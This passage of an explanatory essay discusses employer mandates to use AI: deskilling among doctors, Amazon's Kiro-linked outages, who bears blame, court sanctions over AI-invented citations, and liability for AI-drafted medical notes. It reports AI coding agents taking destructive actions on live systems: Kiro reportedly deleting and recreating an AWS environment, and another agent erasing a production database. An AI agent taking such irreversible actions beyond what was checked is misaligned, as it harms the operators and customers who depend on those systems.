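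If the Polish doctors did get worse, the patients whose adenomas they missed were harmed too. The trial's researchers did not ask patients for consent, because the AI was a routinely approved device and colonoscopy with or without it was normal care. That was reasonable given what people knew in 2021. A clinic that introduces AI today has grounds to tell patients that it may affect how well doctors perform when they work without it.

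### Practice without AI

The most common proposal is to set aside time to work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. According to The Decoder, Omer Ahmad of University College London, whose commentary accompanied the Polish study, also called for regular sessions without AI, as well as training and performance monitoring.

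The Polish study suggests that turning the AI off may not be enough, since the doctors already worked without it for nearly half their patients. If they had become less attentive, more practice without AI would not necessarily help. They might need feedback, such as a recording of the examination that showed what they had missed. Separate audits would at least show whether the practice was working. If AI does improve detection, patients seen on AI-free days may get a worse examination, a problem that audits and simulators both avoid.

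AI tools could be designed to leave more of the thinking to programmers and writers. Wu and colleagues suggest designs that ask for a first attempt, delay help or give only partial hints, and Shen and Tamkin point to the learning modes already in some chatbots. Voluntary restraint is less dependable. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings in the second. For two later pilots, Shen and Tamkin recruited through a different platform and used screen recordings to confirm that participants had followed the rule.

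An employer that requires AI can also make it easier for workers to keep their skills. It can pay them for time set aside to practise without AI and leave those hours out of any usage target, so that practising doesn't put them behind. It can test their unaided work when the requirement begins and once a year afterwards, and give each worker the results, so that anyone whose skill is slipping finds out while the employer can still pay for retraining. The tests should not affect performance ratings, or workers would have a reason to practise for the test instead of the job.

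## The Amazon outages and blame for a required tool's errors

A worker who has to use an AI tool may also have to answer for its mistakes. This problem arose at Amazon after a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. Engineers there had been using Kiro, an AI coding agent that can make changes itself instead of only suggesting them.

Amazon had launched Kiro in July 2025 and pushed its developers to adopt it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, leadership wanted 80% of them to use AI every week and tracked adoption closely. Gizmodo adds that the company reportedly steered staff away from outside tools that engineers preferred, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

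### The December interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with it told the paper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. A senior AWS employee said, according to GeekWire, that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

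Amazon responded on February 20 that the cause was user error in setting access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It said Kiro requests authorization by default before acting. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

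These accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no other figure for its length. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment. If Kiro did delete one, the access settings allowed the damage and the agent caused it.

"User error" is only part of the explanation. A person with the same permissions could have done the same thing, as Amazon says, but few engineers would try to repair a live service by deleting it, and a colleague would normally have checked the plan. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that, according to the Financial Times's sources, the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but their output did not get the usual approval.

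There is much less evidence that the usage target played a part. None of these accounts says that the engineer chose Kiro to meet it. TechRadar reports that using AI once a week was enough, so most developers could have met the target with a harmless task.

### The March incidents

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. In the worst, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

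At a weekly meeting on March 10, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, discussed what had gone wrong. A briefing note for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted this reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). CNBC reported that Treadwell also admitted the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site.

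Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than they should have.

Whoever deleted the reference may have thought the evidence too weak, so the deletion does not prove a cover-up. In its reply, Amazon counted incidents from about a week, while the note described a trend over several months, so AI-assisted changes could have contributed to the earlier incidents even if Amazon's count is correct.

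It is also odd for Amazon to call the cause unrelated to AI when the engineer had acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon presumably means that one person's mistake should not have done so much damage, whatever led to it. That is a sensible way to decide what to fix. But an engineer who opened an old wiki page might have noticed its date, whereas an AI tool can present the same information as if it were current.

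The Financial Times also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. It says that after the December interruption it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

### Amazon's usage policy by late 2026

By May 2026, some Amazon employees were gaming the company's AI usage figures, which Roytburg (2026) covers in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Some had AI agents do needless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank. Amazon said usage statistics would not affect performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures, and one described "so much pressure to use these tools", according to Tom's Hardware. The company closed the leaderboard, and Treadwell told staff not to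 use AI just for the sake of it.

Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers on October 27. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) calls measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, but says they correlate well with results. It also says that teams and individuals who do not adopt AI are falling behind, and tells engineers who have not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so as soon as possible.

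The memo does give engineers a recognised way to say that AI is not helping. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the memo's advice that this is "a finding, not a failing", which engineers should document and take to their managers. The memo also asks managers to find out why the lightest users use AI so little and to check that the heaviest users' output is rising too.

Amazon appears to have kept its 80% target after these changes. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company wants more than 80% of developers to use AI each week. It has also adopted a measure, normalised deployments, that tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. Tilo notes that the memo does not say whether usage figures count in formal reviews or promotions, though it calls them appropriate for engineers to use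 when thinking about their careers.

Amazon's policy is therefore milder than MedTech's fine. Like Duolingo's new policy, it protects engineers whose work is not suited to AI, but it does little for those who object to using AI even when it works well. An engineer who objects could reasonably suspect that low use will affect her career.

### Knowledge, control and a reasonable alternative

Aristotle held that people do not deserve blame for what they do because of force or ignorance. Most philosophers still accept some version of this. A person is responsible for a harm if she knew, or should have known, that she was risking it, and if she had enough control to prevent it. Many add that she must have had a reasonable alternative. All three conditions come in degrees, so meeting one only partly may reduce her blame without removing it.

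People who choose to use an agent often start with small jobs and learn where it fails. A mandate also brings in people without that experience, so the employer has to teach them. If CNBC's account of Treadwell's note is right, Amazon could not yet have taught its engineers everything they needed to know, because it had not worked out the best practices itself.

Engineers did know in general that AI makes mistakes, so a developer who distrusts a tool and doesn't check its code cannot claim ignorance. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells software for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

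The engineer who used Kiro in December may not have known how broad the permissions were, since Amazon says they were broader than expected. The company has not said publicly who set them. The error was the engineer's if the engineer set them, but if another team did, Amazon's phrase "user error" makes the engineer sound responsible for that team's mistake.

An engineer needs time as well as the right settings to control an AI tool. She can tell Kiro to ask before each action, but this gives her little protection if she approves every request without reading it. Companies often adopt AI because they expect faster work, though a weekly usage target does not by itself make anyone hurry. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give AI "a bit too much latitude". An anonymous Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent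 destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

A mandate most directly weakens the third condition, a reasonable alternative, but how much depends on what the mandate requires. An 80% weekly target puts pressure on a developer who wants to avoid AI completely. But she can meet it by having Kiro explain some old code on Monday and still repair a live service by hand on Thursday. If her manager tells her to use Kiro for that repair, she can no longer choose the safer option of doing it by hand.

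Even then, the order excuses her choice of tool only if she made that choice because of the order. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for an act she could not have avoided, if she would have done it anyway for her own reasons. So an engineer can blame the mandate for her choice if she was reluctant and would otherwise have done the work herself, but not if she likes Kiro and always uses it for repairs.

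### The same accident with and without a mandate

Nolan describes an accident with a tool that nobody was required to use. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish. He had chosen the tool and decided how closely to watch it, so it was fair for him to take most of the blame.

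Suppose something similar happens at a large company. An engineer lets an agent repair a live service without checking the agent's plan. Another team has mistakenly given the agent overly broad permissions, and it deletes the service. The table shows what each party should answer for under different rules.

| | Tool optional | Weekly usage target | Tool required for this repair |
|---|---|---|---|
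| Engineer | Choosing the agent and not checking its plan | The same, since she could have met the target with a safer task | Not checking the plan, if she had time and knew how |
| Manager who set the rule | Ordinary supervision | Also for rewarding use without asking whether people check the results | Also for choosing an agent for this job |
| Company | The permissions and the lack of a second check | Also for training everyone whom the target pushes to use the tool | Also for making sure that the agent is fit for such repairs |

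A weekly target for AI use hardly changes the engineer's position, so the December case is weaker evidence against mandates than it first seems. A rule that requires the agent for a particular job changes her position more, because she can then decide only how carefully to use it.

The manager's position changes sooner. A manager who makes a tool available can expect people to avoid it where they think it is dangerous. If she sets a target for its use, she gives them a reason to use it more, and she should foresee that some will use it where they shouldn't. She may reply that headquarters gave her the target. That reply is as strong as the engineer's, and depends on whether she could have objected or asked for better measures.

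The company is responsible for the permissions whether use is required or optional, because no individual user can redesign access to its systems. If it requires employees to use an experimental tool, it also cannot argue that they accepted the risk, as it might with volunteers.

Under a mandate, the manager may deserve more blame without the engineer deserving any less, just as two people who both forget to lock a door may each be fully at fault. The engineer is less to blame only if the mandate reduced her knowledge, control or alternatives. Legal liability can follow different rules.

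### Whether the engineer is a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

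One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They responded wrongly and the plane stalled. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' errors. Elish argues that automation had helped to cause those errors by leaving pilots out of practice.

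The December interruption fits part of this description. Amazon protected the technology by blaming "user error, not AI error". It had a commercial reason to do so because it sells Kiro to customers, which GeekWire observes made any story about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. The engineer also may not have known how much damage the agent could do.

In other ways, the idea of a crumple zone fits this case poorly. The pilots had minutes to understand a failure they had not chosen, whereas the engineer could apparently have had Kiro ask before every action. Amazon did not name the engineer, and none of these accounts mentions any punishment, so the consequences for the engineer seem to have been light so far. Amazon also fixed part of the problem itself by adding peer review and other safeguards.

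The March incident fits less well. The engineer who followed the outdated advice had control over the action and could have checked the advice first, but didn't know it was outdated. Whoever was supposed to keep the wiki up to date shares the blame. Amazon also put some of the fault on its own systems, which a company looking for a scapegoat would have been less likely to do.

Elish's idea would fit much better if a company required an agent for a risky repair, set a deadline that left no time to check the agent's plan, and then blamed the engineer who pressed "approve". The engineer would look responsible because she had the formal power to stop the agent, even though she had almost no practical chance to prevent the error.

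### The duty to use a required tool carefully

Amazon's best reply is that developers who are required to use a tool must still use it carefully. If a delivery company requires its drivers to use its vans, a driver who runs a red light cannot blame that requirement. Amazon asked developers to use AI each week, but it did not ask them to give an agent broad access to a live system and let it work unsupervised.

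Based on the public accounts, this reply is largely right about the December case. The target left plenty of room for careful use, which Kiro's default setting encouraged. Grigorev's accident also shows that people neglect checks even when they aren't required to use AI, because checking is slow and the agent is usually right.

However, the reply depends on careful use being possible. The delivery company must maintain its vans' brakes and set routes that a driver can finish within the speed limit. An employer that requires an AI agent must limit what the agent can damage, teach people how it fails and allow time for review. Suppose a repair takes two hours by hand, or 20 minutes with the agent plus 40 minutes to check its work. If the manager allows 30 minutes, she has in effect ordered the engineer to skip most of the check, even if the company has a written policy requiring care.

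The engineer still has some duty in that situation. She should warn the manager that there is not enough time, and refuse to go ahead if the possible harm is serious. But refusing an order takes more courage than choosing a slower method, and the company should not rely on that courage for safety. Amazon's invitation to report where AI doesn't help could make such warnings easier if managers treat them as findings even when a deadline is close.

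### Whether sign-off prevents errors or moves the blame

Approval by a senior engineer is an obvious remedy for AI errors, whether or not Amazon ever required it. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the reported rule that way. A good reviewer knows the company's systems and may spot a dangerous change that a junior colleague would miss. She also has less reason to defend the change, because she did not produce it.

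A senior engineer has limited attention for reviewing code. Suppose she reviews the work of six juniors, who each used to submit two changes a day and now submit five with AI. At 15 minutes each, her reviews used to take three hours a day and now take seven and a half. She can neglect her own work, delay everyone else's or read less carefully. Even if better tools make fewer mistakes in each change, the remaining ones may be harder to notice among so many good changes.

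Senior engineers were already spending time fixing AI output before the reported rule. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. A sign-off rule could add to senior engineers' work while junior developers' usage figures kept rising.

The same three conditions apply to the reviewer. If she understands the change, has time to examine it and can reject it without penalty, sign-off gives her a real share of the responsibility and probably prevents some errors. But if she has to approve 30 changes a day to keep a project on schedule, the rule mostly adds another person to blame when something goes wrong. It may also make the junior engineer less careful, if he assumes she will catch his mistakes.

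Sign-off on code would also have missed part of what went wrong at Amazon. By the company's account, the March incident involved bad advice and no AI-written code, so a reviewer would have prevented it only if the rule covered actions based on AI advice. In December, limiting access would have been the more useful safeguard. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that neither engineers nor AI should have that much access to production without peer review. Narrow permissions keep an agent from deleting anything outside its access, even when everyone is tired.

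Treadwell's reported plan to add friction only to the most critical changes makes better use of senior engineers than having them review every change. A company could require a second person's approval for any action that might take down a live service, whether a person or an agent proposed it, and use automatic tests to check routine changes. It should count those reviews as part of a senior engineer's job and reduce her other tasks to match. It should also leave rejected changes out of any target for AI use, or she will have a reason to approve changes she should reject.

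## Legal liability when lawyers and clinicians use a required tool

When a lawyer signs a brief or a doctor signs a medical note, the law generally holds her responsible for the contents, whatever software she used to write it. Her employer may have ordered her to use that software, but the employer cannot take over her professional duties.

The most visible AI errors in American courts are invented citations. A lawyer asks a language model for precedents, and it produces a convincing case name, court and date for a decision that doesn't exist. Since 2023, judges have fined lawyers for filing such citations.

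### Sanctions on lawyers and on firms

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. A partner used ChatGPT to find precedents for two motions and added them without checking. A colleague read the partner's additions only for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. The head of their practice group, whose name was on both motions, skimmed one and never read the other. Five citations were invented or wrong. The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, according to the *Sanctions Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama.

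The judge did not punish the firm. Since June 2023, Butler Snow had warned its lawyers that AI could give wrong answers that sound certain, and had required them to get written permission to use it and to check every result. The partner admitted breaking that policy. The type of motion also helped the firm. Rule 11, the federal rule on signed court papers, normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but it does not cover motions over the exchange of evidence before trial. The judge had to use the court's inherent power instead, which requires bad faith or something close to it, and she found neither in the firm's conduct.

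*Lacey v. State Farm* had ended the opposite way two months earlier. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline, then sent it to K&L Gates, the other firm on the case, without mentioning AI. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When the special master, a retired judge handling the dispute, asked about two citations, K&L Gates removed them and sent back a brief that still had about half a dozen AI errors.

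In an order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), the special master called this a "collective debacle". He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 but punished no individual lawyer, because he found their apologies full and sincere. He also threw out the briefs and denied the firms the evidence they had requested, so the client suffered for a mistake she had not made.

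The two decisions partly reflect different views of deterrence. The Alabama judge thought that modest fines had failed to stop lawyers from filing fake citations, while the special master expected the loss of a motion to be enough. The facts also differed, since one partner had broken a clear rule in Alabama, while in California two teams shared the failure and had a chance to correct it.

Butler Snow defended itself by pointing to a policy that restricted the use of AI. A firm that required AI could not do this. It could point to a strict rule about checking the tool's output, but only if its lawyers had time to follow that rule. At ten minutes each, reading the 27 authorities in the *Lacey* brief would take four and a half hours.

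### When the firm supplied the tool

The fake cases in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* came from an AI platform built by the lawyers' firm, Morgan & Morgan. The lawyer who drafted the motions uploaded them and asked the platform to add case law. Eight of the nine cases it supplied were fictitious. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) did not treat the tool's origin as an excuse. The drafter's supervisor and a local lawyer had not seen the motions, which carried their electronic signatures, but the judge held that neither could delegate the duty to check. LawSites' *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reports that he removed the drafter from the case and fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two lawyers $1,000 each.

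A sanction in one court can hurt a lawyer's chances of appearing in another. Mael writes in *Morgan & Morgan Got Caught Submitting AI-Hallucinated Cases to a Federal Court* that a Massachusetts judge later refused to let the supervisor appear in another case. The supervisor had disclosed the fine but hadn't explained what he had changed since, and his application contained other mistakes.

Supplying an AI tool counted against a law firm in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, decided by the New York judge Linda Kevins (2026). An associate who had been admitted to the bar little more than a year earlier had copied much of a brief from someone else's, including two cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but Kevins was not persuaded. The firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of the research service Westlaw, and the associate's supervisor said he did not "really know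 how to use any AI stuff". Kevins concluded that he could not have adequately supervised the associate's use of it. Kevins fined the associate and the supervisor $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

The firm's handbook had rules on AI, but Kevins found the firm's safeguards insufficient. She considered the associate's inexperience but did not accept it as an excuse. Supplying the tool therefore gave the firm and the supervisor more responsibility, but the associate remained responsible too.

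None of these firms appears to have ordered its lawyers to use AI, so courts have not yet decided how much such an order would matter. *Wadsworth* and *Cassata* suggest that it would be a poor defence for the lawyer who signed, though it might persuade a judge to reduce her fine and increase the firm's.

Courts still divide penalties between lawyers and their firms in different ways. In June 2026, a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, Loudon (2026) reports in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) describes a case in which the judge reprimanded only the lawyer. But her former firm had already paid all the legal fees the other side requested in its motion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

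### The duties to verify and supervise

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state makes its own rules, but most states base theirs on the association's models. It says lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they check its output should depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to suggest questions for a witness can check less than one who uses it to find precedents.

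According to the opinion, people who run firms should also have clear policies on which uses of AI they permit, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that staff are trained and follow the rules. Lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently, according to the same opinion. If that happens, a lawyer who objects to AI could face pressure from the profession as well as from her firm.

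Courts have since enforced the supervisor's duty separately. In *Hill v. Workday*, a lawyer signed a brief that cited a non-existent case, and the judge sanctioned her supervisor, Lenden Webb. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re* (2026) says that a supervising lawyer should at least read every filing and check its citations, and cannot delegate this duty to other lawyers or to technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* puts the fine at $1,001. Webb had also missed a hearing and failed to answer a court order, so the case is not purely about poor supervision.

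That standard is demanding for supervisors. A supervising lawyer has more to check when her juniors produce more, as do senior engineers who review AI-assisted code. If she skips some of it, she may breach a professional duty.

Junior lawyers have a limited defence when they follow orders. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer does not break the rules by acting on a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. She might rely on this defence if her supervisor had reasonably decided that a tool protected clients' confidential information. The defence would not cover failing to check that a cited case exists, because nobody could reasonably argue that the check is optional.

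### Three kinds of liability

An injured client or patient, a licensing body and an employer may all respond to the same mistake, on different grounds:

- Vicarious liability makes an employer compensate people whom its employees negligently injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The injured person can usually sue the employee as well, but the employer is more likely to be able to pay.
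- A professional's own duty comes with her licence. A regulator can warn, suspend or strike her off for breaking it, and her employer cannot accept the penalty in her place. Court sanctions against lawyers enforce a similar personal duty.
- Discipline inside the organisation includes warnings, demotion and dismissal. It depends on the contract, the employer's policies and employment law.

Requiring a tool changes little about an employer's vicarious liability for its employees' mistakes, because an employee who uses a tool at work is doing her job whether or not she chose it. A licensed professional's duty also stays largely the same, since she can normally still read what she signs. But the requirement can make it unfair for the employer to discipline her for a mistake, because requiring the tool may have made that mistake likely.

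A court may sanction one lawyer while the firm disciplines another. In a case about invented citations, a lawyer fired her firm's junior attorney and admitted that she had wrongly relied on others' work, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the judge later ordered her to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and ordered a second lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with other lawyers. The junior attorney may have deserved to be fired for careless research, but for most people losing a job is a heavier penalty than paying $4,000.

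### A wrong dose in an AI-written note

Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use an AI note-taker, which listens to each consultation and drafts the record. A doctor tells a patient in severe pain to take 15 milligrams of morphine, and the software writes 50. The doctor has seen 24 patients that day and signs the note without reading it. A colleague later prescribes the dose in the note, and the patient takes it and ends up in intensive care.

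The patient could sue for negligence. A reasonably careful doctor checks a morphine dose before signing for it, and being busy is not normally a defence to the patient's claim. The colleague and the pharmacist may share the liability if they should have questioned such a high dose. If the doctor is an employee, the hospital is vicariously liable for her negligence. But many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, and the hospital may then avoid vicarious liability unless the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for it.

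The hospital may also have been negligent. It should have tested whether the software confused similar-sounding numbers, trained its doctors to look for such errors, and given them time to do so. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, warned in its 2025 guidance on AI note-takers that health organisations may be liable for claims arising from the use of these tools, and that there is little relevant case law.

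The doctor may not have to pay anything herself. The National Health Service covers negligence claims against the doctors its hospitals employ, and American hospitals often insure theirs. But in the United States, an insurer that pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf must report her to a national database, which hospitals check before letting her practise. In principle, an employer may also try to recover the money from its employee. Britain's highest court allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a lorry driver negligently ran over his own father. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or committed wilful misconduct. A hospital that had required the tool would have a particularly weak moral case for recovering the money from its doctor.

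Medical regulators generally hold doctors responsible for notes that AI has drafted. Britain's General Medical Council says doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make when using AI, and Australia's regulator, Ahpra, expects practitioners to check the accuracy of AI-drafted records. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors and pays compensation on their behalf, gives its members similar advice.

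The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing bodies, wrote in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to it. That reasoning fits less well when a doctor is required to use it. A medical board would probably still expect her to read her notes, but it would have good reason to treat her more leniently if her hospital had left her no time. American Medical Association policy says that when a mandate to use AI prevents people from reducing the risk of harm, whoever issued the mandate should bear all the applicable liability. That policy does not bind courts, which might find that the doctor could have prevented the harm by reading one line of her notes.

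The vendor will probably argue that its contract describes the notes as drafts for a clinician to review. That argument is weaker if the company knew that its software confused "fifteen" with "fifty" and neither warned the hospital nor highlighted doses for confirmation. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under the strict liability rules for defective goods. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured European patient could therefore sue the vendor of a newer note-taker without proving negligence, though she would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

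Whether the hospital may fairly discipline the doctor depends on her schedule. Suppose reading a note properly takes two minutes, so her 24 notes take 48 minutes. The hospital expected the software to save doctors time, so it gave each of them extra appointments when it brought the software in. That left this doctor 20 minutes for her notes, or 50 seconds each. She could not have read them all properly, but she could have looked at the doses in four minutes, at ten seconds a note.

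The hospital could fairly tell the clinician to check doses first, but a formal warning for failing to read every note would punish her for the hospital's own schedule. The hospital could look at how long her colleagues keep their notes open before signing. If most of them also sign within a few seconds, the schedule or the training is probably at fault. In its guide to handling safety incidents, NHS England recommends a similar check of whether a comparable colleague would have acted the same way.

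| | To the patient | To regulators | Inside the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Signing an unchecked dose, though the hospital or an insurer usually pays | Breaking her duty to keep accurate records | Only the checks she had time and training to make |
| Hospital | The doctor's negligence, if it employs her, and its own | Running a safe service | Correcting the schedule and questioning whoever set it |
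| Vendor | A defect or a missing warning, depending on local law | Medical-device rules, if they cover the software | Nothing, though the hospital may have a claim under the contract |

The law protects the doctor least against internal discipline. In Britain, an employee who qualifies can ask a tribunal to decide whether her dismissal was reasonable. Most American employees have no such general right, so a doctor there would need to rely on her contract, her union or the hospital's procedures.

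A patient may have more power than the doctor to refuse note-taking software. Some American states forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees, so a patient there can have the software switched off for the appointment. A doctor who refuses to use it may be disobeying her employer.

### Overriding an AI recommendation

A doctor can usually correct an AI-written note without asking anyone, but overruling an AI recommendation is harder if hospital policy tells staff to act on it. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California with 15 years' experience. An AI alert warned that her patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was wrong, because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood results that triggered it. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would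 face discipline if she turned out to be mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required.

A hospital can reasonably require a second opinion here, since an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than untreated sepsis. Threatening a nurse with discipline whenever she is wrong is harder to justify. It encourages her to follow alerts she has good reason to doubt, which wastes her experience and may harm patients when the recommended treatment is riskier than a blood test. A fairer policy would judge her decision by what she knew at the time and examine mistaken decisions to follow the AI just as closely.

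Few laws give clinicians an explicit right to override AI. California requires health insurers to have a licensed professional, not AI alone, decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary. The rule applies to insurers, so it doesn't protect a nurse from her own hospital's policy. California also forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who report concerns about patient safety. That law could protect a nurse who reported a faulty alert, but it might not cover her if she ignored the alert without reporting it. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, wants nurses to have a right to use their professional judgement when AI disagrees with them.

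Professional duties may help more than these laws do. A nurse who follows an instruction she knows to be dangerous can put her licence at risk, so she has a strong argument that her employer is not allowed to give it. That argument helps her much less when she only suspects that the AI is wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires of employers

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a right to override. It imposes duties on "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems in their work, when a system is high-risk. Article 26 requires them to:

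- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs;
- assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if the system may present a serious risk;
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work to which those workers will be subject.

Article 14 also requires providers to design these systems so that the person overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output, or stop them. If a hospital made a nurse responsible for overseeing a high-risk system but threatened to discipline her for any mistaken override, it would have trouble showing that it had given her real authority. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

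These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices, they now begin on August 2, 2028.

The Act would also miss many required tools. A note-taker that only drafts records probably isn't high-risk, and neither is an AI research tool in a private law firm, although the Act does list AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk. The duty to inform workers does not require employers to get their agreement. It covers workers who are "subject to" a system. That clearly includes someone whose shifts an AI assigns, but it may not include a doctor who only operates an AI tool. Workers with bargaining rights can have more say.

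A broader duty concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Since February 2, 2025, organisations have had to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI are sufficiently AI-literate, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage literacy. Parliament resisted, and the employers' duty seems to have survived the 2026 amendments in a softer form that requires them to support staff literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level. Under either wording, the duty falls on the employer and does not require anyone to use AI. A hospital could meet it partly by showing doctors real AI-written notes that contain wrong doses, which would also help a doctor who prefers to write her own.

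## Religious exemptions from using AI at work

American law gives most workers no right to refuse an AI tool, even one whose mistakes they will have to answer for. Religious objectors are an exception, because employers must accommodate them unless doing so would burden the business too much. In 2026, two workers asked for religious exemptions from using AI, and both employers agreed without a lawsuit.

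### Erin Maus and David Durman

Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, is a Unitarian Universalist, a member of a liberal religion with no fixed creed. In April 2026 she asked her employer, a large technology and entertainment company, to excuse her from using AI. According to *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith* (Sargeant and VanFleteren, 2026), she argued that using AI conflicted with her faith's emphasis on the inherent worth of every person, and she also raised ethical and environmental concerns. The company agreed in May. In *The Pope’s AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* (Gil, 2026), she says she now writes and reviews her code by hand, "which seems crazy to say" because two years earlier there was hardly any other way to do it.

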